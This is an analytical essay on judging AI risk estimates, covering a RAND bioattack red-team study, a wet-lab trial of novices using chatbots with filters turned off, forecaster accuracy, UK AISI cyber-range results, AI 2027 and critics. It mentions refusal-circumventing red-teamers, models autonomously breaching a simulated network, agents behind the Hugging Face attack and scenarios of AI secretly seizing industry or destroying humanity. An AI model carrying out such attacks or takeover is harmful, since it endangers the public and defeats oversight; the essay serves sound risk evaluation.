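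One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Their scores therefore reflect the developer's safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. An extra team of people skilled at getting round refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, but the researchers attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers. That plan also went through a less demanding scoring process.

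Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, but they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024) argued that the RAND exercise and a similar experiment were more useful as guides for designing further research than as definitive findings.

### The laboratory trial

A written plan leaves out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience on that work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

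The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with very different effects. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the group without AI succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

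The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

Suppose an analyst expects novices without AI to cause $100 million in biological harm a year, and assumes that the harm rises in proportion to their success.

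| Effect of AI on success | Expected loss per year | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | $74 million | −$26 million |
| 1.42 times | $142 million | +$42 million |
| 2.62 times | $262 million | +$162 million |

An analyst who interpreted "no significant difference" as "no effect" would enter zero in the last column. A $50 million safeguard that removed all the added harm would not be worth its cost under the middle estimate, but would be worth more than three times its cost at the top of the range.

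Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI is safe.

The trial counts against very high estimates. A risk model that assumed a mid-2025 chatbot would make a novice ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task should use a lower figure. The AI group was still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests a smaller benefit.

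The models used also limit what anyone can conclude from the trial. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, but one of the trial's senior researchers notes that four new leading models came out during the trial (METR, 2026). Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial therefore does not show that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4 as a precaution a month before the trial began.

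Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Participants could do one stage of the work, choosing the right materials, entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on to use both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

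This matters because many people had taken the trial as evidence that laboratory skill was the main barrier. If bad advice from the models caused many of the failures, better models could prevent them without anyone becoming more skilful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they predict that future trials will find a larger effect. The people who chose the right materials may also have been more capable, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general.

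### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people who did not know the trial's result to predict it. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the result.

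| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. The trial is much weaker evidence that the forecasters overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Their two medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is inside the trial's interval.

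METR notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so there was reason to expect a large effect. But the superforecasters could consult the same public evidence, and their forecasts were much closer to the result. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although there were only 17 of them, and another sample could easily have produced a different median.

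By contrast, FRI's forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tests of AI itself. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Parry and colleagues also mention that benchmark scores have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

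The two findings are compatible, because a model can answer expert-level questions well while a novice struggles to ask the right ones or to use the answers. If an organisation decided that experts were generally too alarmed and halved all their forecasts, the forecasts of AI benchmark scores would become even less accurate.

### Faster progress in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

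A model that starts with one-hour tasks would reach 8-hour tasks after two years at the November rate and about 34-hour tasks at the February rate. A company that scheduled its safeguards using the November estimate, and expected a dangerous ability in two years, would have had only about 14 months at the February rate.

Even the February estimate was soon too low. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was the start of a new, faster trend. The estimates described past progress and became forecasts only when someone extrapolated them, but planners had little other evidence to use.

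In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that it had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that AI solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours, which may be the time for a single run.)

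AISI described these results as a lower bound on what the models can do. A typical run used 73 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, whereas AISI's February trend was based on a limit of 2.5 million per task. An attacker with a larger token budget might therefore do better than the trend suggests.

However, the result may overstate how easily the models could break into a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) still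 says that AI progress changes the risk calculus for all organisations.

AISI measured an ability and did not count victims. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases show that people are using AI for real attacks, but an analyst would also need to know how many attacks there were in total, how many would have happened without AI and how much they cost.

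### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is harder to score than a single estimate because it is a story. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research, and in one of its two endings AI destroys humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since graded their early predictions.

A grader has to divide a scenario into separate claims, each with a date and a way to tell whether it came true. Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right. All 20 will come true only about 1% of the time, but on average 16 will. A grader who asks whether the whole scenario happened will therefore almost always fail it. One who only counts correct claims may be too generous, because writers can raise the count by including things that were bound to happen. It is fairer to compare the scenario's accuracy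 with that of a simple forecast, such as last year's trend continuing.

Claims about speed take more judgement to grade. Suppose the writers predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow from 1 hour to 16 hours within a year, but it grew to only 8 hours. Progress was 47% of what they predicted if measured in hours, and 75% if measured in doublings, because the length doubled three times instead of four. At the same relative pace, an event they expected in two years would take more than four years by the first measure and 32 months by the second. Doublings are the better measure if growth is exponential, but a grader should choose the measure before seeing the result.

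The writers aren't neutral judges of their own forecasts. They know best what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean, but they can also pick the reading that came true. Their reputation depends on the grade, and so does the attention governments and companies give their next forecast. They might also grade themselves too harshly to appear honest. Independent graders who didn't know who wrote each claim would be more convincing, and they could start from the writers' published grades.

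A scenario this detailed will probably predict some events too early and others too late, and an overall average can hide both errors. The claims that can be checked first are mostly about capability, while the catastrophe comes at the end. If those early claims prove accurate, they would support the scenario's forecast of how quickly AI improves, but they would be weak evidence that AI will turn against people.

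### Forecasts of harm and harms that safeguards prevent

FRI's survey shows that forecasters expect harm to rise less steeply than capability. Parry and colleagues asked the same forecasters for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in success therefore led them to roughly double their original estimate. This is reasonable, because a novice using a chatbot is only one way such an outbreak could start.

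A year without an outbreak would hardly help show whether 0.3% or 0.7% is the better estimate, since such a year is 99.7% likely under the first and 99.3% likely under the second. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a lower median, 0.18%, but forecasting a laboratory trial well doesn't prove that they can forecast epidemics.

For more frequent harms, a successful safeguard can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. The invented company predicted 60 ransomware attacks a year with its model and 20 without it. Suppose it installs a filter that stops 90% of the extra 40, and 23 attacks happen. That is very close to its forecast of 24 with the filter, but a critic who compared it with the forecast of 60 could say the company was wrong by a factor of almost three.

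The company can't claim to have been right either. A sceptic who expected the model to make no difference would have predicted 20 attacks, and random variation could easily turn 20 into 23. If attacks occur independently, a count of 23 is only about 1.2 times as probable on the company's forecast as on the sceptic's. A more effective filter makes it harder to tell from the number of attacks whether the company needed it.

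A fair score would therefore need forecasts with and without the safeguard, recorded before anyone knows the outcome. It would also need evidence about what would have happened without the safeguard. The company could introduce the filter in some regions a few months before others, if the delay were safe enough, and compare the number of attacks. It could also give testers the unprotected model, or count the harmful requests that the filter blocks. Blocked requests alone would exaggerate the benefit, because many come from curious users or criminals who would have failed anyway.

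Anyone scoring an estimate also needs to know what kind it is. The fair test of a planning figure, such as Britain's estimate of 65,000 swine flu deaths, is whether the evidence at the time made an event of that size plausible enough to justify the cost of preparing for it.

### The critics of catastrophe estimates

Several critics argued in 2026 that estimates of AI catastrophe went beyond the evidence. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have long opposed predictions of environmental catastrophe wanted analysts to examine the steps that would lead to a disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. They accepted that AI could help people do terrible damage, but thought the debate had given too much attention to human extinction.

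The two writers give RAND's 2025 extinction study as an example of inconsistent assumptions. The study treated it as a serious possibility that AI could secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases, but it treated the limited number of nuclear warheads as an obstacle to extinction. They ask why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

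They also argue that every prominent incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They note that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment. This is a strong reason not to treat the attack as typical of the products people use. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and developers have to test every new model, so an estimate of the risk from developing AI should include accidents during testing.

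*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times, took a similar view in October. It pointed out that experts do not agree that extinction is likely, and that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering and oversight failures that known security practices could fix. Disagreement among experts is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster and of safety, and known practices reduce the risk only where people follow them. In December, Haigh admitted that none of his security advice was new, but said that the urgency was new.

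The editorial also said that AI-enabled hacking had so far relied on faster or more sophisticated versions of traditional methods. Two months later, AISI reported that the Astra models had devised new techniques during the Zero Energy test. This result makes past attacks a less reliable guide to future ones, though it doesn't refute the editorial, which was describing real attacks.

CSIS complains that claims about AI and terrorism often come from "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and CSIS expects terrorists to keep using methods that they know will work. It also thinks that practical experience, equipment and materials remain major obstacles to biological attacks. The historical record supports this: Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among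 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017%. (Their report misprints this as 0.0001%.)

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, replies that planners rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis gives this some support, although SecureBio was also involved in it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* accepts that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, but argues that this should not end the inquiry.

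Demonstrated use is a sensible way to estimate how much harm AI is doing now, but a poor way to decide when to start building a safeguard. METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent filters for chemical and biological questions probably took months to develop. The same applies to hacking. If a filter takes six months to build and AISI's February trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time the filter is ready.
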